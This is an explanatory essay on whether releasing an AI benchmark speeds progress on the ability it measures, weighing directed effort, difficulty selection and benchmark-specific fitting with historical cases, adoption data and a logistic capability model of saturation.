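# The evidence on whether releasing an AI benchmark speeds progress on what it measures

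## What a benchmark release is and what it could speed up

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. There are benchmarks for reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, medical knowledge and many other subjects. Scores tend to rise fast. Every existing system may do poorly on a new benchmark, but within years, or even months, the best systems get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from this pattern.

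Such a climb may simply record progress that AI was making anyway. Publication may also have contributed, if developers saw a new target and worked towards it. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the scores alone, and a score can also rise without much change in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The parts of a benchmark

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines an AI benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* adds that a community of researchers typically chooses this combination as a shared framework for comparing models. Shared use matters to whether a release speeds progress, because developers have little reason to compete on a test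 that nobody else uses.

MNIST is about the simplest example. Each task is a small image of one handwritten digit, and the system has to output which digit it is. The score is accuracy, the percentage of images it gets right. As with most classic benchmarks, the images are split into a training set and a test set. Developers may use the training set however they like to produce a model, the program that recognises the digits, but they use the test set only for scoring. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes this same procedure, with people competing to rank highest on the test set. A leaderboard is the public table of that ranking. MNIST still has one, although current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*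 (2025).

This arrangement is looser for language models. They train on enormous crawls of the web, so, as Hardt points out, an evaluator no longer knows what data a model was trained on before the test. The tasks have changed too. MMLU, a typical benchmark for language models, is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions that a model answers without a training set made for the purpose.

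A benchmark's release is the date on which its first scores and either its tasks or a description of them become public. Some organisers put every question and answer online. Others withhold the questions. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a programme that tests volunteers' models on unpublished data in a closed environment, so that developers cannot train on it. A description and a few low scores are enough to give developers a target, but their web crawlers can collect the answers only if the items are published. Releasing only a description and scores could therefore redirect research while leaving far less room for memorised answers.

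Many releases include a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people got on the same benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI systems, and sampling adults who are demographically representative and have at least an upper secondary education. On a specialist chemistry benchmark, that group's baseline would be very different from that of chemists, so "above human level" means little without knowing who was tested.

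A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its practical maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. The practical maximum is usually somewhat below 100% because test sets contain errors. For example, a model that correctly reads a 7 loses the point if someone labelled the image as a 1. The practical minimum can also be above 0%, since random guessing averages 25% on questions with four options. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation statistically and distinguishes it from stagnation and from reaching human level. A benchmark has stagnated if the leading models bunch together at a low score, and a new kind of model may still spread them out. A benchmark on which models have passed the human baseline can still rank them. Time to saturation is the time from a benchmark's release until it meets a stated threshold for saturation,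 so it depends on the threshold chosen.

### The causal question

The release effect of a benchmark is the difference between the improvement observed on its tasks after release and the underlying trend. The underlying trend is the improvement that would have occurred on the same tasks had the benchmark not been released. A team could measure this trend by writing a hard benchmark, keeping its existence secret from developers, and recording the best score among the newest models each month.

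Nobody can observe both lines for one benchmark over the same months. Once the tasks are public, the secret line is a counterfactual and has to be estimated. Researchers on AI risk already reason this way. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "marginal risk" as the risk that its release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For benchmarks, backfilling can help with the estimate. It means running models that predate a benchmark on it to recover the trend before release. Another aid is difference-in-differences, which compares the change on released tasks with the change on similar unreleased ones.

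It would be a mistake to draw the missing line flat, or even straight. Ho and colleagues model a score with a simple formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope, which is low when the tasks differ widely in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With α set to 1, a model that improves from four units below the benchmark's difficulty to three units below goes from about 2% to 5%. The same one-unit improvement, from half a unit below to half a unit above, takes the score from 38% to 62%. Steady progress in capability can therefore produce scores that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. This means a steep climb after release is not evidence of a release effect without an estimate of how steep the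 climb would have been anyway.

A larger claim, about the effect of benchmarking as a whole, is easy to confuse with this one. Hardt holds that competitive leaderboard climbing has been the main way machine learning advances. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes benchmarks as steering progress as well as measuring it. Both could be right even if the release of any single benchmark made almost no difference, since developers without that target would have had dozens of others.

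### Score, measured ability and ability in general

"Progress" after a release can mean three things. Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 spreadsheets, and the system has to find the one formula error planted in each.

The score is the percentage of those 500 errors that a system finds. The measured ability is skill at finding formula errors, including those in spreadsheets outside the set. NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the included questions and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and developers who report one number often don't say which of them it is meant to estimate.

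The usual way to check for a difference is a fresh test, a new set of tasks built to match an existing benchmark and unseen by the models tested. A fresh test measures the ability better than the existing benchmark does, but still imperfectly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the psychologists' word "construct" for the unobservable trait that a test is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) similarly separates the task in a benchmark from the phenomenon of interest. Construct validity concerns how well a dataset and its metrics represent what a researcher makes claims about, and Raji and colleagues (2021) apply the concept to machine learning in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. In the spreadsheet case, a system might do just as well on 500 new planted errors and still be poor at auditing a real company's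 accounts, where nobody planted the errors and some of them are not in formulas at all.

General ability is broader still, covering many kinds of task, most of which have nothing to do with spreadsheets. Researchers approximate it with a capability index, which gives each model a single number estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains such an index, cautions that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general. It also concedes that an index made from benchmark scores has most of their limitations.

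A release could affect these three outcomes by different amounts, and possibly in different directions. Engineers who spend a quarter on spreadsheet errors can't use that time to work on translation or proofs. If their work teaches a model something broadly useful, general ability rises too. Otherwise, the release has shifted progress from other tasks to spreadsheets, and total progress might be slightly lower than it would have been without the release.

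### Splitting an observed gain

A rise in the score after release has three possible components: the underlying trend, real targeted gain, and benchmark-specific fitting. Real targeted gain is improvement in the measured ability that developers achieved because they had the benchmark to aim at. Benchmark-specific fitting means score gains that do not carry over to fresh tests of the same ability. The release effect on the score is the sum of targeted gain and fitting, but only targeted gain counts as an effect on the measured ability.

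The numbers in this example are invented. When the benchmark is released, the best system finds 10% of the spreadsheet errors. Eighteen months later, the best system finds 80%. Suppose we also knew that the best system at that later date would have found 50% if the benchmark had not been released, and that the actual best system finds 68% on a fresh test of exactly the same difficulty.

| Part of the gain (invented figures) | Calculation | Points |
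|---|---|---|
| Underlying trend | 50 − 10 | 40 |
| Real targeted gain | 68 − 50 | 18 |
| Benchmark-specific fitting | 80 − 68 | 12 |
| Observed gain | 80 − 10 | 70 |

Here the release raised the score by 30 points and the ability by 18. If the ability would have reached 68% at month 24 without the release, then the release also brought that level of skill forward by six months. The table doesn't measure general ability, which would require other tests.

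Because scores follow an S-curve, equal gains in percentage points do not mean equal gains in ability. The underlying trend accounts for 57% of the gain in points, but 61% if one uses Ho and colleagues' formula to convert the same scores to the capability scale. The difference is small here but could be large for a benchmark with scores close to the floor or ceiling.

The other caution is that real gain can be hard to separate from fitting. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, is a clear case of fitting, since a model that has memorised the location of an error has not learned to find errors. Training on the test task, which means using training data that resembles a benchmark's tasks or format but excludes its test items, is harder to classify. Hardt compares it to cramming for an exam, where the better-prepared student may outscore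 the more capable one. Suppose a developer generates ten thousand practice spreadsheets with planted errors. The model might learn to check formulas, which is a real gain, or that the benchmark's makers tend to hide errors in the last row, which is fitting. Both would look like ability on a fresh test made by the same people with the same habits. The measured size of the fitting component therefore depends partly on how much the fresh test differs from the original.

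### Three explanations for a fast climb

Each of the rival explanations puts most of the weight on a different row of the table.

- **Directed effort:** developers work on what a new benchmark tests, and so improve that ability sooner than they otherwise would have.
- **Difficulty selection:** builders choose tasks because current systems fail them, which places a new benchmark just beyond what those systems can do, so that ordinary progress soon carries scores upward.
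- **Fitting:** developers raise the score on the particular test by means that do little for the ability.

All three can be true at once, as they are in the invented case, where the dispute is over how much each contributes. They may also reinforce one another. A benchmark just out of reach attracts developers because work on it produces results quickly, and the practice data they then make can both improve the skill and fit the model to the test in the same training run.

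The proportions matter for judging whether AI progress is speeding up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for the automation of AI research, at which companies would have to strengthen their precautions. The proposed procedure is to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then determine whether a new model breaks it. A climb that comes from difficulty selection is not an acceleration, because the systems were improving at the old rate when a new test came into range. Targeted gain is a real acceleration, though possibly confined to one skill. Fitting can break the trend without any added ability. In the invented example, an auditor who went by the public score would put the pace at 1.75 times the underlying trend, while on fresh spreadsheets it was 1.45 times. Scores near saturation understate progress because,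 as Ott and colleagues note, they stop reflecting actual improvement.

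## The view that releases speed real progress

The argument that publishing a test speeds up a field is older than the deep learning boom. It begins with machine translation and speech recognition, two fields that had lost their funding. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, reported to the US National Academy of Sciences that machine translation did not work well. In 1969 Pierce wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition, comparing most of its researchers to mad inventors. Neither field got any US research funding between 1975 and 1986, according to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015).

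The recovery started with Charles Wayne, an official on loan from the National Security Agency to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1985 he designed a speech recognition programme around what Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the common task method. The organisers published a detailed task definition, scoring software and training data at the start, and held back the test data for periodic evaluations. NIST did the scoring, and each team had to explain its methods to the sponsor and the other teams. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says no other sort of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

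Some researchers complained that the method was like being back in first grade. "But it worked," says Liberman. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, whereas all 274 at a large computational linguistics conference in 2010 used published data and evaluation methods. Organisers have since applied versions of the method to translation, speaker identification, image analysis and many other tasks. Liberman says error rates generally fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off at a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. He thinks this cultural change probably mattered more than the other two causes he names, the growth of digital text and advances in machine learning. A stronger claim is that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that applied the method systematically.

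Moritz Hardt makes a similar case for the years since 2010 in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. His main example is ImageNet, a benchmark on which systems sort photographs into categories. He considers it inseparable from the success of deep learning in the 2010s. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them online for everyone to use, and progress continued anyway.

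### From a target to an ability

A shared score makes methods comparable. Before the DARPA programme, two teams could each announce a working speech recogniser, tested on their own recordings with their own definition of an error, and nobody could say which was better. A common test shows which is better, though only on what it covers.

Researchers can then compare methods and choose among them. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour because the scoring software was automatic and public. Image researchers worked in much the same way with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They tested neural network designs on it, which took little computing power, and then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet.

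This selection helps only if the winners are really better, and Hardt has some good evidence that they are. Models that rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher on other image datasets too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The ranking was the same, although accuracy generally does not carry over from one dataset to another. So competition on ImageNet did identify better methods, but this doesn't show that researchers would have taken much longer to find them without it.

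Hardt also doubts that this stability extends to language models, partly because of training on the test task. On benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

Rankings also attract people and money. An abstract published by AAAS (2011), the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the main effects of DARPA's common tasks may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication between scientists. Many groups joined the evaluations without funding because taking part had become valuable in itself. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, credits the resulting research communities with a critical part in AI's move from hand-written rules to machine learning. Benchmarks were originally used to inform funding decisions, but their use has since widened. According to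 *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. Company executives also quote scores to shareholders.

The last step, training models on tasks like those in a benchmark, is more recent. If a program can check the answers to a task, a developer can let a model attempt it many times and reinforce whatever the model did on the successful attempts. This training needs many tasks with checkers, and a benchmark can serve as the template. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks in which a system must fix a problem in a real Python project, and unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended) determine whether it succeeded. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) list SWE-smith, a collection of 60,000 tasks in the same style, as a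 benchmark. Ranking models takes far fewer tasks, though, and they found that three well-chosen tasks per benchmark nearly reproduced the order of the systems they tested. A collection of 60,000 is much more useful for training. Developers can also choose pretraining text to match a benchmark's subject matter.

People who worry about the risks of advanced AI often accept this mechanism and regret it. They argue that a new capability benchmark gives companies a target to race towards and helps them improve their models, and that visible progress attracts more investment. Others reply that good benchmarks are worth publishing because they improve forecasts and would help to verify international agreements. Both groups agree that publication speeds progress, but they mostly reason from the mechanism, so their agreement adds little evidence about how large the effect is.

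### How much the history can show

Liberman's fixed percentage is a rate of improvement, and it can't show by itself whether the evaluations sped progress. If E is the part of the error rate above its eventual limit and r is the share of that part that disappears each year, then E(1 − r)^t remains after t years. With an invented starting error of 40%, a limit of zero and an r of 15%, the error is 34% after one year and about 18% after five. To credit the evaluations with this decline, one would need to know r for the years before they began. No such rate is available because almost nobody was measuring then, as the 1983 conference shows.

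Several other things changed at the same time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) previewed a later article by Liberman and Wayne in its magazine. According to the preview, DARPA's breakthroughs came from the common task method together with ambitious quantitative goals and strong multiyear funding, and the teams also drew on ever larger datasets and rapidly growing computing power. Some of the funding arrived because of the method, so it should count as part of the method's effect, but computers would have become faster anyway.

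A shared benchmark also did not guarantee steady progress. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, speech recognisers stalled around 2000, when they still got 20–30% of the words wrong. Progress later resumed. The benchmark was available during both periods, so its existence alone cannot explain the change in pace.

Even if the DARPA evaluations did accelerate speech recognition, releasing an ordinary benchmark today might do much less. Wayne's teams received money, met regularly and had to disclose how their systems worked. A new benchmark may consist of a paper, some tasks and scoring code, and developers can report a score on it without telling competitors how they achieved it. That removes one of the main ways the common task method was supposed to spread good ideas.

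Hardt calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". His claim that leaderboard competition has been the main way machine learning advances describes how researchers worked, not how fast they would have progressed using another method.

### The fields with the most measurement

Comparing fields might provide better evidence than the history of any one field. If measurement speeds progress, heavily measured fields should improve faster than lightly measured ones. Shi and colleagues report roughly this pattern. They built software for running AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on more than 80 benchmarks. For the 54 they evaluated, they also looked for earlier scores in papers, leaderboards and model reports, and plotted the best reported score over time where they could find comparable figures.

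Mathematics and software engineering had the most closely tracked benchmarks, and scores on several of them rose quickly towards the maximum. Gains were sparser and often slower on long documents and tool use. Shi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which frequent measurement encourages developers to optimise, optimisation produces rapid gains, and those gains attract more attention. They also warn readers to treat the score curves only as "an observational record of community progress".

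That warning is important because sparse measurement alone can make progress look slow. If the best systems in two fields improve at the same steady rate, but testers publish results every month in one field and once a year in the other, the best reported score in the second field will stay flat for a year at a time and lag behind the true level for most of it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sparsely measured fields may appear slower partly for this reason. Their early and late scores also often come from different set-ups. Only 16 of the 54 benchmarks have historical results that share at least one model or piece of agent software with the new tests.

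Progress may also lead to more measurement, because people like to measure things that are already improving. An organiser has more reason to maintain a leaderboard when new entries keep beating the old record, and a company has more reason to run a test that its next model will do better on. The feedback loop includes this effect too, since rapid gains attract attention. The observed association would then combine the effects in both directions, and the curves don't show how much each contributes.

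A third possibility is that the same feature of a task leads to both the benchmark and the progress. An exact answer or a unit test makes a task easy to put in a benchmark and suitable for reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore have made fast progress in mathematics and programming even if nobody had published a leaderboard. Shi and colleagues suggest that clear, verifiable scoring may explain why developers optimise these tasks so quickly.

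Tasks that are easy to check aren't always solved quickly, though. GSO tests whether systems can make existing software run faster, and a performance test scores the result automatically. It remains hard, while many competitive programming problems are close to solved. Both belong to software engineering, the field with the most benchmarks, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the length of the tasks or how far beyond existing systems they were at release.

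The same study also contains a more direct sign of targeted effort. On several benchmarks, the best scores that others had reported were higher than any Shi and colleagues obtained with general-purpose models and agent software. They attribute these gaps to specialised models, software built for a particular kind of task, or larger computing budgets. This seems like decent evidence that developers who aim at a benchmark can outscore strong general systems on it, though the specialised systems might do no better on a fresh test.

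A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on many. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, a single factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation in scores on the 54 benchmarks. The models ranged from small, cheap ones to flagships, which alone would produce a large general factor. Developers aiming at all the popular benchmarks at once would also produce one. The size of the factor therefore does not show that work on individual targets contributes little.

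### Which releases become targets

This mechanism can't work if developers ignore a new benchmark, and adoption is one part of it that researchers have measured. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements for 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one model release.

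A few benchmarks appeared much more often than the rest. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed, compared with 24.5% for the tenth most frequent benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth.

The dataset includes only benchmarks that at least one developer chose to highlight, so these figures probably overstate how much attention a typical new benchmark gets. But developers also run internal tests that they don't advertise, and a benchmark could influence their work without appearing in an announcement.

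If public adoption even roughly indicates effort, releases probably have a small effect on average, with a few mattering far more than the rest. Suppose that 95 out of 100 releases change nothing and the other five each bring an ability forward by six months. The average gain is then about nine days, but someone who studied only those five would reasonably conclude that benchmarks drive progress in the field. ImageNet and the DARPA evaluations are famous because they became common targets, so their histories are a poor guide to what happens when a research group publishes another test.

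Even for popular benchmarks, it is unclear how much their popularity contributes to progress. Baack and colleagues argue that developers highlight benchmarks partly as marketing, to show progress. A developer with that aim will favour tests on which its model has already improved, so this is another case of possible reverse causation. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 came out that year. They may have prompted more work on planning, or their makers may have written them because models had recently become able to plan. Wide adoption also does not predict saturation after controlling for a benchmark's age.

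A test's quality seems to have little influence on whether developers target it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was the ninth most popular benchmark in the dataset. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in developers' announcements came after that report. Effort aimed at such questions would partly go into matching wrong answers.

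Developers fully or partly created 36 of the highlighted benchmarks on which they evaluated their own models, so they could have started work on those tasks before release. If they did, a comparison of progress before and after release would count some of the effort directed at them as part of the underlying trend.

AIME 2025 has the opposite problem, because developers did not need it to start training models on competition mathematics. It is one year's edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2024 edition was also among the five most popular benchmarks. If having competition mathematics as a target did speed up progress, the effect began when developers first took up this kind of problem, so the release date of the 2025 edition does not mark its start.

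## The view that difficulty selection explains fast saturation

If builders tend to choose tasks that AI systems are already close to mastering, scores would climb steeply after a benchmark's release even if the release did nothing to speed progress. A benchmark can't rank systems if they all pass it or if none will pass it for twenty years, so builders look for tasks that the best systems fail today but might manage fairly soon.

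Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating quickly can mislead people about whether progress is accelerating, because the benchmarks' slopes and relative difficulties are unknown. Their formula is score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, α is the benchmark's slope, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. It can be used to calculate how fast scores could rise under ordinary progress.

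### Saturation at a constant pace

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitted formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in the scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65.

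The fit doesn't use release dates. In a later plot of capability against date, the best models of each period lay near a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Refitting the formula on 100 random selections of the benchmarks gave a median rise of 0.54, so the figure doesn't depend on any one test.

This growth rate is enough to work out how long a climb takes. Reversing the formula turns a score s back into a distance between capability and difficulty:

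α(C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 10% gives −ln 9, and a score of 90% gives ln 9. To get from one to the other, α(C − D) has to rise by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4. The difficulty D stays the same while C grows by 0.55 a year, so:

time from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 / (0.55α) ≈ 8/α years

With no release effect, a benchmark with a slope of 4 takes two years to saturate, and one with a slope of 8 takes one year. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone would put the two-year figure between 1.6 and 2.4 years.

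These slopes are illustrations, but they seem realistic. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's public code to convert scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, into positions on Epoch's capability index. A score of 50% is about 162 on the index and 95% is about 176, so the climb from 10% to 90% covers about 21 index points. Epoch AI set the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On the scale with WinoGrande at 0, those two models are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart, depending on the version of Sonnet, which gives a slope of roughly 5 or 6 and a climb of about a year and a half. This is only a rough check, as the post comes with a warning to take its curves "with a huge grain of salt".

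The curve is steep when the tasks are similar in difficulty, because a system that can do a few will soon be able to do most. Epoch AI treats a steep curve as a sign that a benchmark will saturate quickly.

Long tasks probably have steep curves for another reason, which Lewis (2026) gives when discussing software tasks in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. If a system must get every step right, its chance of finishing is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With twenty steps, a system that gets 90% of steps right finishes only 12% of the tasks, and one that gets 99% right finishes 82%. Benchmarks for AI agents contain many tasks like this, so we should expect some of these benchmarks to go from nearly hopeless to nearly solved after a fairly modest improvement in accuracy on each step.

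### Choosing the starting score

Builders can't control how fast AI improves, but they can decide how far beyond current systems to place a test. For a starting score s, the time to reach 90% is:

years to 90% = (ln 9 − ln(s / (1 − s))) / (0.55α)

| Best score at release | Years to 90%, α = 4 | Years to 90%, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
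| 80% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At low scores and a slope of 4, making the starting score ten times lower adds only about one year to a benchmark's life. A benchmark that starts at 0.1% spends the first half of its life below 10%, even though systems are improving throughout. Ho and colleagues give the extreme example that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

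Recent advice to builders is to aim for the top of this table. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider a benchmark dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommend that leading models start between 0.1% and 10%. At a slope of 4, such a benchmark would last between two and four years. They also cite the "-200%" rule of Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, which says questions should be so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. "Three times better" has no definite meaning on a capability scale whose zero is arbitrary, but the practical point is that one benchmark can be much harder than another even when models score 0% on both at launch.

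Humanity's Last Exam, for example, had low initial scores by design. Its makers built it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. When it came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. "The low scores were the point," according to the University of Sydney (2026). The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year.

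With a slope of 4, ordinary progress takes a benchmark from 8% to 50% in 1.1 years. Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared about a year after the exam, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached roughly 40–50%, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass*. This rapid rise is therefore about what the formula predicts with no release effect. But the agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a different slope would have predicted a different date, and nobody has measured the exam's slope independently of this rise.

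### Keeping the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam also tested every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly. The Brighter Side of News reports that this screening involved more than 70,000 attempts and left about 13,000 questions for experts to review.

Selection of this kind makes the models' first scores understate their real ability, through regression to the mean. Whether a model answers a question correctly depends partly on luck. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of getting each of 10,000 questions right, with its answers varying from one attempt to the next. A builder asks each question once and keeps the 8,000 or so that the model gets wrong, so the model's first score is 0%. On a second attempt at these questions, the same model will score about 20%. If it instead always gets the same 2,000 questions right and the rest wrong,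 its second score will also be 0%.

Luck in screening can't explain much of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Leading models scored between 2.7% and 8% on the finished exam, so even if all those points came from questions the models had missed in screening through bad luck, the effect was only a few points. The effect also appears in full the first time anyone reruns the models, so it can't produce a climb that continues for a year.

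Mistakes specific to the screening model probably matter more. Another model makes different mistakes, so it can score higher on the surviving questions without being better in general. Benchmark builders were using models to select questions well before 2025. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2019, used models to write wrong options and other models to filter out easy questions. The task in ANLI is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote examples for it that were meant to fool a model, and saw immediately whether they had succeeded.

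Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how this selection affects scores. They filtered four existing language tests separately against each of 18 "adversary" models. For each adversary, they trained many weak classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples. They removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until few were left to remove. Then they gave each filtered test to all 18 models, which they had trained separately to take the tests.

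On one of the tests, MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, since MNLI, like ANLI, has three possible answers. The choice of which examples to keep alone turned a nearly solved benchmark into one close to chance, so a low launch score is poor evidence that current systems lack an ability altogether.

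Phang and colleagues also found that filtering hurts the adversary most. A model evaluated on a test filtered against its own base model almost always fell in the rankings and never rose. The same pattern appeared in ANLI, where RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in the second and third rounds of collection, scored markedly below chance on the examples from those rounds. Most other models scored around chance, and the largest models of the newer DeBERTa family did better. Some of the early progress on such a test may come from replacing the adversary with a model that has different weaknesses.

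Filtering can also lower the highest score that systems can reach in practice, which may delay saturation. With stronger adversaries, more of the remaining examples were ones on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be hard, but others are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, and better systems will not reliably match a wrong label.

A recent experiment shows how quickly a filter can stop working. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for judges in Ukraine and tried to remove those that a model could answer without seeing the question. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and rejected an item if Haiku picked the right answer at least five times. Haiku was right 38% of the time before filtering and 20% of the time on the 8,128 items that remained, below the 25% expected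 from guessing. Testing each item eight times left much less room for luck than testing it once.

GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, still got 51.5% of the remaining items right with the question hidden. The filter worked much better against most other models. Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku on the whole set and corrected for their tendency to favour particular answer positions, such as option A. Four of them, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scored clearly above chance, while the others stayed within about three points of it. This result is expected under difficulty selection, because a stronger model can answer items that a weaker one gets wrong. But the experiment measured guessing from the options, so GPT-5.6's success is not evidence that it reasons better about law.

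### Which benchmarks people build and remember

Benchmark builders choose which skills to test as well as which questions to ask. A research group that sees models beginning to write correct proofs has more reason to build a test of proofs than a test of a skill that models show no sign of developing. The release will then come shortly before an improvement that it did not cause.

Something like this may have happened in 2024. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared from about that time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Developers were also introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at these subjects. He describes the pattern as "testing what you hope (or fear) you've taught". But the timing doesn't establish which led to the other. Two well-known mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, date from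 2021, so developers had such targets for years before reasoning models.

People also pay more attention to benchmarks whose scores later rose. Suppose 100 benchmarks have a slope of 4 and difficulties spread evenly from 0.5 to 4.5 units above the best current system, which therefore scores 12% or less on each. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, scores on 15 of them will pass 90% within three years, after about two and a half years on average. The average for all 100 would be five and a half years. An article about rapid AI progress would probably use some of those 15 as examples.

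Databases of scores can have the same bias. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are already widely used, and people have little reason to keep running a test on which every model scores zero. Even so, the hardest benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data were still well beyond the best models of late 2025. Studies of benchmark lifetimes need to count benchmarks that are not yet saturated as unfinished rather than leave them out.

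### Disputes over the capability scale

The calculation depends on D, which is hardest to estimate when a benchmark is new. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Few models have done well on those tests, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the score. If the estimate is 0.3 units too high, the benchmark will saturate more than six months earlier than predicted. Someone comparing the prediction with the outcome might then wrongly conclude that the release sped up progress.

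Errors in the questions also make it harder to fit a curve to benchmark scores. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 40% on its hardest tier and 43% on the others, and Epoch AI now rescales the old scores to correct for this. Without the correction, a system that solved every valid problem would score only around 60%, so it would be wrong to fit a curve that rises to 100%.

The S-shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The choice matters moderately in the middle of the range and much more near the floor. With a slope of 4, the S-curve takes 2.0 years to go from 10% to 90%, while a straight line as steep as the curve's midpoint takes 1.5 years. From 1% to 90%, the figures are 3.1 and 1.6 years. So the argument that ordinary progress can move scores through the middle of the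 range in a year or two seems fairly safe, but the long benchmark lifetimes in the top rows of the table are much less certain. Builders who follow the advice to launch when scores are near zero may gain less time than they hoped.

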